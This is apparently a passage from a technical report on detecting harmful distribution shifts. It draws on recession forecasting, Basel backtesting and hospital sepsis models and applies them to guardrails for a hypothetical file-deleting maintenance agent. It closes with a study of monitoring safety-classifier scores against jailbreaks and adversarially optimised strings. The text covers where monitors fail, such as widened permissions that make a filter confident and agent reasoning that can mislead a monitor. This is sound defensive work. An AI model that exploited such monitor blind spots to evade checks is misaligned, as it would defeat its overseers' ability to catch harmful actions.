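Even filtered probabilities can make a model look more reliable than it would have been in real time if they are calculated afterwards. *Calling Recessions in Real Time* (Hamilton, 2010) describes a filter for quarterly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) that closely matched the official US recession dates from 1947 to 2004. But Chauvet and Hamilton had used revised growth figures and estimated the filter's parameters from the whole period, including quarters after the ones it was classifying. When they repeated the exercise using only the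 data published by each date, the filter was considerably less reliable, and they recommended waiting one more quarter before announcing anything.

A monitor for an agent can have the same problem. Its logs are rarely revised, but it may take weeks to learn which deletions were wrong. A fair test has to replay the records in the order they became available.

### Calling recessions as they happen

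Recessions provide decades of evidence on how these models perform in real time. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) sets the official US recession dates, and it waits until it is sure. In April 1991 it announced that a recession had begun the previous August. It later decided that this recession had ended in March 1991, the month before the announcement.

Forecasting a regime change turned out to be much harder than recognising one. In 1988 the economists James Stock and Mark Watson began publishing monthly recession probabilities from a model that fitted earlier recessions extremely well. Throughout the recession of 1990–91, the model's forecasts for three and six months ahead stayed below 50%. Hamilton traces the failure to one indicator, the gap between interest rates on companies' short-term debt and on government bills, which had jumped before every recession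 in the original data but hardly moved before this one. The model's estimate of the current regime did signal a recession by November 1990.

Hamilton's own rule is designed only to recognise recessions. It declares one when the probability for the previous quarter exceeds 65%, and declares it over when the probability falls below 35%. The gap between the thresholds keeps small changes in the probability from reversing the declaration. For the five recessions that began between 1980 and 2007, the rule's announcements came between seven months before and three months after the NBER's. The first four announcements were simulated using the data available at the time, and the last was made publicly. The first was arguably a false alarm, because it would have come in November 1979, while the NBER dates the peak of the economy to the first quarter of 1980. The announcement for the 2001 recession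 would have come in February 2002, after that recession had ended.

The rule was also slow in the financial crisis. In October 2008 it gave a 46.9% probability of recession. The figure did not rise to 88.4% until January 2009, after a report that GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 3.9%. The rule then dated the start of the recession to the last quarter of 2007, the same date the NBER had announced a month earlier. The delay was over a year because the rule received only one observation per quarter and needed about five. An agent that produces hundreds of observations a day could supply five in minutes, although each might contain less information.

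Chauvet and Piger used monthly data on industrial production, income, sales and employment, which should be faster. Piger's published probabilities first passed 50% in November 2008, with the data for August. They reached 99.2% with the September data, then fell to 16.1% with the October data because production and income had briefly grown again. The recession continued until the middle of 2009, so anyone who acted on that figure alone would have relaxed far too early. Chauvet and Piger had guarded against this by requiring three consecutive months above 80% to declare a recession and three below 20% to declare it over. Their rule would have announced on 1 January 2009 that a recession had begun in February 2008. It identified the recovery in January 2010, about six months after the recovery began.

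More data can also produce unjustified certainty. Hamilton and Owyang built a model of employment in 48 US states that put the probability that a national recession had begun by the second quarter of 2007 close to 100%. Hamilton distrusts the model because it assumed that recessions explained everything the states had in common and that the states were otherwise independent. A monitor would make the same mistake if it treated errors from several hundred test machines as independent evidence, because a failure in the server that checks their permissions would make all of them return errors at once.

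### Jump models

A hidden Markov model has to estimate its regimes from past data, and *Dynamic Factor Allocation Leveraging Regime-Switching Signals* (2024) lists circumstances in which the estimates go wrong, such as too little data or a regime that is rare. Statistical jump models are a newer alternative. They sort observations into groups of similar ones but charge a fixed penalty for every switch between groups. In a common form, the model chooses the regimes $s_t$ and a typical observation $\mu_s$ for each regime so as to minimise

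$$\sum_t \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x_t - \mu_{s_t}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \cdot (\text{number of switches}).$$

The first term measures how badly the observations $x_t$ fit their assigned regimes, and $\lambda$ is the penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero, the method ignores time and reduces to a standard clustering algorithm, as *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Asset-Specific Regime Forecasts* (2024) notes.

The penalty delays detection. Suppose each turbulent day fits the turbulent regime better than the calm one by 10 units, and each switch adds a penalty $\lambda$ of 50. The model then switches on the sixth turbulent day, when the improvement in fit first exceeds the penalty. If the market calms down after eight days, the model will relabel all eight as calm, because switching there and back adds 100 units of penalty and improves the fit by only 80. It will therefore have raised an alarm for a turbulent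 period that no longer appears in its reconstructed history.

Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024), in *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, compared jump models with hidden Markov models on the main stock indices of the United States, Germany and Japan from 1990 to 2023. They used each model to run a simple strategy that held the index in the favourable regime and only a risk-free asset in the other, and they included trading costs and a one-day delay. The jump model reduced volatility and the largest loss from a peak, compared with both the hidden Markov model and holding the index throughout. It also raised annual returns by roughly 1% to 4%, depending on the country.

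This shows that the jump model's signals were more useful to a trader, but not that they were earlier or more often right. Nobody knows the true regimes of a stock market, and Shu and colleagues chose the penalty that had given the best trade-off between return and risk in earlier data. Each needless switch costs a trader a little money, so persistence is valuable. The maintenance agent could destroy a customer's only records on the first day of a new regime, so a five-day delay might do far more harm than a few needless requests for approval.

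### Basel backtesting: a rule that checks another rule

Bank regulators have long used a much simpler method to check whether a safety rule still holds. Banks that trade in financial markets must hold capital to absorb losses, and many use their own models to calculate how much. The calculation is based on value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of regulators, explains how to test this figure. The bank counts exceptions, which are days when it loses more than it estimated the day before. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or roughly one year.

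The count then falls into one of three zones. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind them, assuming that exceptions are independent:

| Share of days the model really covers | Green: 0–4 exceptions | Yellow: 5–9 | Red: 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
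| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A single threshold at five exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models that produce twice as many exceptions as they should. A threshold at ten would almost never reject an accurate model, but would accept 77.9% of models that produce three times as many exceptions as they should. The Committee concluded that no single threshold was good enough.

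The regulator therefore responds differently in each zone. Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the green zone multiplies its value at risk by 3 to calculate its capital. The multiplier rises to 3.4 at five exceptions, then in steps to 3.85 at nine, and reaches 4 in the red zone. The first increase roughly restores the intended 99% coverage. Five exceptions suggest a model that covers only 98% of days, and if losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% figure is about 1.14 times the 98% figure. A bank in the yellow zone can avoid the increase only by showing that its model is sound, so the regulator doesn't have to prove a fault. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic.

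The current version, *Internal models approach*, has multipliers from 1.5 to 2 and calls the middle zone amber. It also tests each trading desk. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of the bank's model, which is a fallback in the sense used here. A day for which the bank cannot calculate a result counts as an exception, so missing data can't improve its score.

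Backtesting is slow, however. A model that covers only 95% of days takes on average 100 trading days to produce its fifth exception, and banks formally count exceptions once a quarter. Each exception also stays in the 250-day window for a year, so the penalty can continue after the problem has ended.

#### March 2020

The market crash at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic produced exceptions much faster. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) found that nine of the largest US banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. An accurate model should produce about 0.6 in a quarter. The resulting multipliers would have raised capital requirements by $3.3 billion.

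US regulators prevented this by first letting banks cap their multipliers at their December 2019 level, and later excluding every exception between 6 and 27 March 2020 from the count. ECB (2020) reports a similar step in the euro area, where the central bank lowered a different multiplier to offset the increase. Regulators feared that higher requirements during a crisis would make banks lend and trade less, which would deepen the crisis.

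The 1996 framework had allowed for such a case, warning that a major regime shift could cause many exceptions at once, all for the same reason, and that a regulator might then simply require the bank to update its model quickly. RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020) confirms that US regulators generally consider whether a regime shift has occurred before they depart from the usual multiplier.

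Whether the exceptions were false alarms depends on what backtesting is meant to detect. Abboud and colleagues argue that they were mostly due to the market, not the banks' models. They ran several standard models on a simple mix of shares and bonds, and even the best had 6 exceptions in the quarter. That model updated its volatility estimate every day, but the relationship it relied on had changed too, with each day's shock now having a larger effect on the next day's volatility. If backtesting is meant to find badly built models, it may therefore have raised false alarms. But it correctly showed that value at risk no longer covered 99% of days, since losses were exceeding the estimates about ten times as often as intended.

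For a safety rule, the second reading matters more, since a rule that has stopped working is dangerous even if nobody could have written a better one. But the regulators also had a reasonable case for leniency, because the automatic response might have done more harm than the problem it was meant to address. The test counts losses on the positions a bank held the evening before, and over March 2020 the largest banks more than offset these losses with profits from new trades.

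The security team could run a similar test on the maintenance agent. Suppose the rule allows 1% of deletions to be wrong, as long as a backup exists. The team could check 250 deletions a month and count the mistakes, holding a review at five and tightening the rule at ten. The main difficulty is finding the mistakes. A bank knows its losses the next day, but people may not miss a deleted file until the annual audit, so someone would have to inspect the files or ask their owners. The method also can't help with irreversible deletions, where even one mistake may be too many.

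### A two-state model for the maintenance agent

Suppose the reporting team puts customer data on five test machines at the end of each quarter and removes it a week later. The agent takes 100 actions a day on these machines. As in the earlier example, 2% of its actions produce permission errors normally and 6% when customer data is present. In the quarter-end state, the guardrail should require approval for every deletion.

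If quarter-ends could begin on any day, the chance of one beginning today would be about 1 in 84, or 1.2%, and once begun, it would have a 6/7 chance of continuing each day. A day with six errors multiplies the odds of the quarter-end state by 14.5. If the state was almost certainly ordinary beforehand, one such day raises the probability of quarter-end to about 15%, and a second raises it to 70%.

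The calendar can improve this considerably. If the team sets the chance of a switch to 50% on the last day of the quarter and 0.1% on other days, six errors on 30 June give a probability of 94%. The same six errors on 15 May give only 1.4%. The disadvantage is that if a team moves customer data in mid-May, the monitor will need three days with six errors each to reach 70%, instead of two. This approach also suits maintenance windows and monthly payroll runs, because people know roughly when they will come and what they look like.

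Agents rarely have much history. The jump model in *Dynamic Asset Allocation with Asset-Specific Regime Forecasts* uses 11 years of data and is refitted twice a year. After one year, the maintenance team would have data from four quarter-ends, covering 2,800 actions. That is enough to estimate the 6% error rate to within about one percentage point, but four switches provide little evidence of how often unscheduled ones occur. Unlike economists, the team can create the regime deliberately. It could put fake customer records on a few machines, restrict access as usual, and measure how the errors change.

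The team also has to work out what each state means for the safety rule, because the model only groups similar observations. *ASRI* (2026), which presents an index of risk in cryptocurrency markets, labels one state "Crisis" but warns that the state reflects high volatility over long periods, and that risk need not be at crisis levels throughout. The maintenance team can answer its question more directly by scanning for customer records than by looking at any pattern of errors. The two-state model is useful mainly where such a scan is impossible or too slow to run before every deletion.

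The guardrail's response can also distort the evidence. If the agent attempts fewer deletions while it waits for approval, it will receive fewer permission errors, and the filter may return to the ordinary state even though the customer data is still there. The monitor should therefore calculate the share of attempted deletions that produce permission errors, and leave its estimate unchanged on days with no attempts.

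The filter fails most seriously when the environment enters a regime that the model does not contain. Suppose an administrator widens the agent's permissions by mistake while customer data is on the machines. The errors disappear, and each error-free day divides the odds of the quarter-end state by about 64. The probability assigned to ordinary conditions approaches one just as the agent gains the ability to delete everything. If a fault instead makes half of all actions fail, the filter assigns the quarter-end state a probability near one, although the chance of 50 errors in 100 actions in that state is less than one in $10^{33}$. The probabilities of the two states always add up to one, so they can't both be low when neither state fits.

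The denominator of the update formula partly solves this, since it measures how likely today's observation was under all the known regimes together. A very low value suggests a new regime, so a team could use the denominator as an OOD score. Adams and MacKay's algorithm handles new regimes better because it learns each one from scratch, but it doesn't recognise old ones when they return. Neither method would react quickly to the widened permissions, because a day without errors is not unusual when two are expected. A direct check of the agent's credentials would find the change at once.

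## Harmful shifts: separating changes that matter from those that do not

Of the methods described so far, only the Basel count of exceptions measures whether a rule still works. The others detect change, which is often harmless, and leave a person to decide whether it matters. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) applies a model that predicts incomes from Californian census data to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The inputs in the two places differ from California's by similar amounts, but the model's error rate was 17.1% in California, 14.9% in Washington and 27.8% in South Dakota. A monitor that compared only the inputs would probably have raised an alarm in both places.

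### Measuring risk directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harm itself. Let $R_{\text{ref}}$ be the average loss under the accepted conditions, $R_{\text{now}}$ the average loss today, and $\varepsilon$ the increase that the rule's owners are willing to tolerate. A shift is harmful if

$$R_{\text{now}} > R_{\text{ref}} + \varepsilon.$$

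Every other shift is benign, however strange the new inputs look. If the people who approved the rule set an absolute limit on harm, that limit can replace the right-hand side.

A monitor that checks only the maintenance agent's inputs can raise a false alarm over the new video files, which are safe to delete, and miss live customer data that arrives under an unchanged label.

The result also depends on how the security team measures loss. Suppose 1% of deletions are wrong both before and after the live data arrives. If the team only counts wrong deletions, the measured risk doesn't change, even though a mistake that used to waste an hour's work can now destroy the only copy of a record. The method requires a loss with a fixed maximum, so the team could assign a loss of 1 to destroying an irreplaceable record and 0.001 to wasting an hour's work. If every wrong deletion now destroys an irreplaceable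 record, the measured risk rises a thousandfold, from 0.00001 to 0.01.

### Comparing two bounds

Nobody knows either risk exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore calculate an upper bound $U$ on the reference risk once, from labelled reference data, where a label is the known outcome of a case. They then update a lower bound $L_t$ on the current risk each time a new label arrives, and raise an alarm when

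$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

A false alarm can happen only if at least one bound is wrong. If $U$ is too low with probability at most 2.5%, and $L_t$ is ever too high with probability at most 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An ordinary confidence interval can't guarantee the 2.5% limit for $L_t$, because checking repeatedly adds false alarms here too.

Suppose engineers checked 1,000 of the maintenance agent's deletions before approving the rule and found that 11 were wrong. If all mistakes are equally bad, the observed risk is 1.1%, and a standard calculation gives an upper bound of about 2%. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current risk exceeds 5%.

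The lower bound can come from the same kind of betting as a conformal test martingale. For each possible risk $m$, a gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the true risk is higher. One such bet multiplies the capital by $0.10/m$ after a wrong deletion and by $0.90/(1-m)$ after a correct one. Against $m = 5\%$, the capital doubles with each wrong deletion and shrinks by about 5% with each correct one. If the true risk is $m$ or less, the capital reaches 40 with probability at most $1/40$, or 2.5%. The lower bound is the smallest $m$ against which the capital is still below 40.

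| Deletions checked | Wrong | Capital against a risk of 5% | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 5.9 | 3.2% | No |
| 100 | 13 | 74 | 5.4% | Yes |

After 50 checks the observed risk is already 12%, more than ten times the reference figure, but six mistakes could still be bad luck.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow the risk to drift. In that case they test the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a late change. If the first 1,000 checks find 1% of deletions wrong and the share then jumps to 13%, the average doesn't exceed 5% until after another 500 checks. To fix this, they start a new test at every observation, which weakens the guarantee just as combining bets with CUSUM does. To keep false alarms at least 10,000 observations apart on average, the team would have to run each test at an error probability of 0.01%.

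In their experiments, the monitor raised no alarm for many visible changes. They gave a classifier handwritten digits that were blurred, displaced or covered with a zigzag, and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10%. Only displacement was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest of the three. They also added three levels of fog to photographs and tested a model that returns a set of possible labels. Only the thickest fog consistently made the sets miss the correct label too often.

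### When labels are scarce

Risk tracking requires someone to find out which deletions were wrong. If the maintenance agent makes 2,000 deletions a day and engineers check 1% of them, the 100 checks in the example take five days. At a 13% error rate, the agent makes about 1,300 wrong deletions in that time.

Cao proves that part of this delay is unavoidable if the monitor decides when to request a label using only the labels it already has. When labels are scarce, the worst-case delay is at least about

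$$\frac{\ln A}{h} + \frac{1}{b},$$

where $A$ sets how rare false alarms must be, $h$ is the divergence between the new risk and the accepted limit, and $b$ is the share of cases the team can afford to label under normal conditions. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence, as in Lorden's formula. The second is the wait for the next label. If the team checks every hundredth deletion, a change just after one check goes unexamined for 99 deletions.

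Observing inputs takes no extra work, so Cao uses them to decide when to request labels. When a run of inputs looks unusual, the monitor requests a label for every input, but it raises an alarm only on the basis of the labels. This is a good use for an out-of-distribution score because unfamiliar inputs are often safe, and here flagging a safe one mainly leads to extra labeling.

In a census task about travel times, with a normal labelling rate of 0.2%, the input-triggered monitor detected harmful shifts after roughly 860 to 1,050 observations. The fastest of three monitors that relied on labels alone took at least 18 times as long. But when Cao changed the outcomes without changing the inputs, the input-triggered monitor missed the change in all 500 runs, each lasting 200,000 observations. A hybrid that also requested some labels regardless of the inputs missed it in 49 runs.

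This method can request many labels even when a shift is harmless. After the move to Washington, where the income model's performance improved, the monitor requested more than 99% of the labels. The maintenance team would have a similar problem with the video machines, since engineers might have to inspect almost every deletion until someone added the new files to the reference data.

### Predicting errors without labels

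In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) make up for the missing labels by training a second model, the error estimator, to predict how wrong the first model will be on each input. This can be easier than the original task, because the estimator only has to recognise the kinds of input that the first model handles badly.

Their estimators were poor at predicting the size of an error, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from the rest. It works in three steps:

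1. On labelled reference data, choose a cutoff for the true error and another for the predicted error, so that at most 20% of the cases the estimator flags have small true errors. Among the cutoffs that satisfy this, choose the pair that catches the most large errors.
2. After deployment, track the share of cases the estimator flags.
3. Subtract the share of wrongly flagged cases found in the reference data, allow for statistical uncertainty, and raise an alarm if the result exceeds the reference level by more than the tolerance.

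For example, the estimator might flag 10% of reference cases, with 8% being correctly flagged large errors and 2% being wrong flags. If it later flags 18% of cases, the method gives a lower bound of 16% for the share of cases that now have large errors, before allowing for uncertainty. This bound is valid only if wrong flags still make up no more than 2% of all cases.

Amoukou and colleagues created thousands of shifts in four datasets on house prices, bike rentals, credit and health. They checked each alarm against the result of the same test when it was given the true errors. Their method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

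They also trained income models on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The shifts began at observation 3,300, and the average detection came at observation 3,727. Some of the missed shifts may have been tiny, because the researchers set the tolerance to zero.

The assumption about wrong flags held in only about half of Amoukou and colleagues' experiments. In the others, the share of wrong flags usually rose by less than one percentage point, and the rise rarely affected the result. They argue that a large rise would require a shift specifically towards cases that look difficult but aren't. The maintenance agent's video files could cause such a shift if the estimator has learned that very large files are risky to delete.

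A concept shift causes the opposite failure. The error estimator's predictions depend only on the inputs, so the monitor would not raise an alarm about the live customer data, no matter how many deletions it observed. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, because it doesn't cover missed detections.

#### Correcting the predictions with a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid relying on the proxy's accuracy by collecting a few true labels throughout. In its simplest form, their estimate of the current risk is

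$$\hat R = \bar p_{\text{unlabelled}} + \big(\bar \ell_{\text{labelled}} - \bar p_{\text{labelled}}\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average loss according to the proxy and $\bar\ell$ is the true average loss. Suppose a language model reviews 1,500 of the maintenance agent's deletions and judges 4% of them wrong. Engineers check another 100 and find 6% wrong, but the language model had judged only 3% of these wrong. The estimate is then $4\% + (6\% - 3\%) = 7\%$.

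The correction makes the estimate right on average, however good or bad the proxy is. If a shift makes the proxy worse, the difference in brackets changes too. A good proxy makes the estimate more precise because its mistakes vary less than the losses themselves. A bad one would add noise, so the method multiplies both proxy terms by a weight, which it lowers when the proxy's recent judgments agree poorly with the labels. A failing proxy therefore delays detection, but the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

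Zhang and colleagues tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step:

| Task | Risk exceeds the limit | Alarm with labels and proxy | Alarm with labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| A language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

The proxy shortened the delay by a fifth in the first task and an eighth in the second. A method without any labels raised no alarm in the image task during the period tested. The choice of proxy made a larger difference. With GPT-4.1 judging the answers, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 for a much smaller model. False alarms in the question-answering task stayed below the 15% target, but that target is loose, and a stricter one would lengthen the delays.

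The guarantee requires the labelled cases to represent current conditions. If the maintenance team learned about mistakes only from complaints, it would miss every lost file that nobody had looked for yet, and the correction would be too small. Engineers would instead have to investigate a random sample of deletions.

### WATCH: adapting to mild shifts

WATCH, which Prinster and colleagues built around weighted martingales, also needs labels, but it instead tests whether a change in the mix of inputs can explain the model's recent errors. If the change can explain them, the system adapts. Otherwise, it raises an alarm.

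Suppose a model estimates how likely a file's owner is to need it, and the strangeness score is the gap between this estimate and what engineers later find. In the reference data, 80% of the files are logs and 20% are media. After the video machines arrive, half are media. A new media file gets a score that 2% of the reference logs and 50% of the reference media files exceed, because the model has always been worse at media. An ordinary conformal p-value gives every reference file the same weight:

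$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 11.6\%.$$

WATCH gives more weight to files that have become more common, so its p-value is

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 26\%.$$

The file no longer looks so strange, because the calculation now allows for the larger number of media files. In general, with scores $v_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to one,

$$p = \sum_i w_i \Big[\mathbf{1}\{v_i > v_{\text{new}}\} + u\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i = v_{\text{new}}\}\Big],$$

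where the sum includes the new case, $u$ breaks ties at random as before, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each weight is proportional to how common such an input is now, divided by how common it was in the reference data.

The complete procedure runs two martingales in parallel:

1. The main martingale starts with equal weights and bets on the scores, which depend on both inputs and outcomes.
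2. A second martingale bets only on how far each input lies from earlier ones. When its capital passes a threshold, the inputs have probably changed.
3. WATCH then freezes the reference data and trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The classifier's output provides the weights, which WATCH keeps updating.
4. If the weights account for the change, the main martingale's p-values become evenly spread again and its capital stops growing. If they don't, the capital continues to grow until the system raises an alarm.

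Together, the two martingales suggest what kind of shift has occurred:

| Inputs-only martingale | Main martingale | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Mild covariate shift, which WATCH has adapted to |
| High | High | Covariate shift too severe for reweighting |
| Low | High | Concept shift |

Reweighting fails when the new inputs have no counterpart in the reference data. If the team had never checked any media files, no choice of weights could show how the model performs on them. The diagnosis can also be wrong when both kinds of shift happen together. If the video machines and the customer data arrived in the same week, both martingales might grow, and the table would suggest a severe covariate shift.

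#### Experiments with WATCH

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients after 500 observations. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, so no alarm was necessary. The standard martingale raised one, but WATCH didn't, and its intervals were also narrower. In a test on photographs, WATCH raised no alarm when the images were slightly or moderately brightened, but it did when 70% of them were severely brightened.

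The researchers then introduced concept shifts and compared WATCH with the betting version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk tracking. These are the average delays, in observations:

| Data | WATCH | Risk tracking | WATCH, with restarts | Risk tracking, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

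WATCH is three to five times faster than risk tracking in the first two columns of results, where the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. Most of this advantage disappears in the versions with restarts, which allow an average of one false alarm in 20,000 observations. With restarts, risk tracking is slightly faster on the bike data.

Risk tracking raises an alarm only if losses have risen beyond the tolerance. WATCH bets on unusually small errors as well as large ones, so it could raise an alarm after a concept shift that made the model more accurate, which would be a false alarm for a safety rule. A team could use WATCH for early warning and diagnosis, and risk tracking to decide whether the rule still holds.

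#### A corrected assumption

The false-alarm guarantee in WATCH requires its weighted p-values to be independent. Early versions of the paper wrongly claimed that this held under broad conditions. A later version includes a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value is correct individually but two of them are not independent of each other. Prinster and colleagues added a condition they call bag sufficiency, under which each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. The practical version of WATCH already assumes that observations are independent apart from the change in inputs, so it meets this condition automatically and the experimental results still hold.

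An AI agent could easily violate the condition because its next action depends on what happened last. For example, it might retry a locked folder. Prinster and colleagues list agents among the systems that others could extend the method to.

### The sepsis model at Michigan

The University of Michigan's hospital had to make this judgment in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It was using a model, sold by the software company Epic Systems, that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the model off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) explains that the model was producing spurious alerts because the patients had changed. Many now had fevers caused by a virus, so a fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before. This change in what a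 fever indicated was a concept shift, and it came with a covariate shift in who was in hospital.

Nurses' complaints about the number of alerts, rather than a statistical monitor, led the hospital to pause them three to four weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later measured the increase across four health systems. The model issued alerts for 9% of patients per day in the week of the first COVID-19 case, 11% a week later, then 15% and 21%. Over six weeks, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of daily alerts rose by 43%. A monitor that tracked only the share of patients with alerts would probably have detected the change before the hospital acted.

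It is less clear whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and they note that hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the additional alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts take up nurses' time, and hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis. The shift was therefore almost certainly harmful if the chosen loss includes the burden on staff, but the evidence is incomplete if the loss counts only wrong alerts.

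Slower changes can also do damage. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates how much worse another sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, performs on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alerts than it originally did. A nurse would hardly notice a decline of that size spread over nine years.

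### Later evidence from hospitals

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor that needs no labels on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks, so the true labels would always arrive late. The monitor compared the distribution of the model's outputs with reference data, much like the most successful method in Rabanser and colleagues' image tests.

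The monitor detected differences between age groups, between patients from different sources, and between community and academic hospitals. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. After those changes, the model became noticeably worse at ranking patients with respiratory disease by risk. The monitor did not detect a shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for heart damage. It might have missed a shift, or the new test might have hardly affected the predictions, in which case the result was correct.

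Subasri and colleagues found no significant shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but a 14-day window revealed one in April 2020, during the first wave. A monitor that averages over too long a period can miss even a change that is obvious to hospital staff. The study was retrospective, and the researchers tuned the detection threshold to their data, so a hospital that installed such a monitor today might get worse results.

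Risk tracking has a similar weakness when labels are scarce or unreliable. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* examines chest X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19, and concludes that a model's measured performance is a poor proxy for whether its inputs have changed. This supports monitoring inputs as well as risk, particularly where true labels are slow or expensive to obtain, though it is not a flaw in risk tracking that it ignores harmless changes, since it is designed to do so. In the study, the performance of the input monitors depended heavily on the number of images and the characteristics of the patients.

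Most of this evidence comes from researchers replaying old records. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a recent feasibility study, found few reports of monitoring systems in routine hospital use. For the maintenance agent, a replay could at least show how many wrong deletions would have happened before each monitor's alarm, if somebody had checked a random sample of the old deletions.

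## Monitoring language-model agents and their safety classifiers

Hospitals record the same measurements for every patient, so a monitor can compare them directly. A language-model agent produces text and actions, and its developers have to decide which numbers to extract from them. The main options differ in what they can reveal and what they cost:

| Signal | What it can reveal | Cost and gaps |
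|---|---|---|
| Safety-classifier scores | Requests or actions that look more or less dangerous than before | Almost free if a guardrail already runs the classifier, but blind to dangers the classifier does not recognise |
| Text embeddings | New topics, languages or formats, even when the scores stay the same | An extra calculation for each text, and alarms for many harmless changes |
| Tool-call sequences | Risky combinations of steps | Negligible while the agent runs, but the team needs recorded runs and rules about which data is sensitive |
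| Error and refusal rates | Changed permissions, broken tools, new kinds of request | Free, but slow, because each observation is only a yes or a no |
| Internal activations | Changes inside the model that its actions do not yet show | Requires access to the model's internals and a new fit for each model |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model calculates from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Refusal rates are the hardest of these signals to interpret, because a rise could mean that users have started making more dangerous requests or that the provider has released a more cautious model. Developers can also monitor an agent's written reasoning, although it can mislead a monitor.

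### Detecting a change in classifier scores

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested how well a monitor can detect a shift using only a safety classifier's scores. The study used four classifiers: DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which are small models with 86 million parameters each, and Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, which are language models about a hundred times larger.

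Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from one of five altered collections:

- harmful prompts that GPT-4o had paraphrased
- prompts in Singlish, a Singaporean variety of English
- harmful requests inside long harmless texts
- real jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to fool a classifier

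With 20 random seeds and two window sizes, this made 800 test cells.

The monitor used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. To set the alarm threshold, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest statistic in each, and took the 97th percentile. This accounts for repeated testing, because a harmless stream causes a false alarm only if its largest statistic exceeds the threshold. But the threshold is only right for streams about as long as those 50.

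The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams. Leong counted a detection as validated only if the alarm came after the shift and a parallel stream without a shift stayed quiet, which was true of 694 cells, or 86.8%. The other 106 were therefore failures to stay quiet and not missed shifts. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It also varied with the combination of classifier and shift:

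| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Optimised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 28 |

Of the five shifts, optimised strings took the longest to detect for DeBERTa but the least time for Llama Guard 3. A team that tests its monitor on one classifier therefore can't assume the same delays on another.

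Between 2.0% and 9.5% of the unshifted 500-prompt streams produced a false alarm, depending on the classifier. At those rates, a service handling 50,000 prompts a day would have roughly two to ten false alarms daily.

#### What the alarms mean

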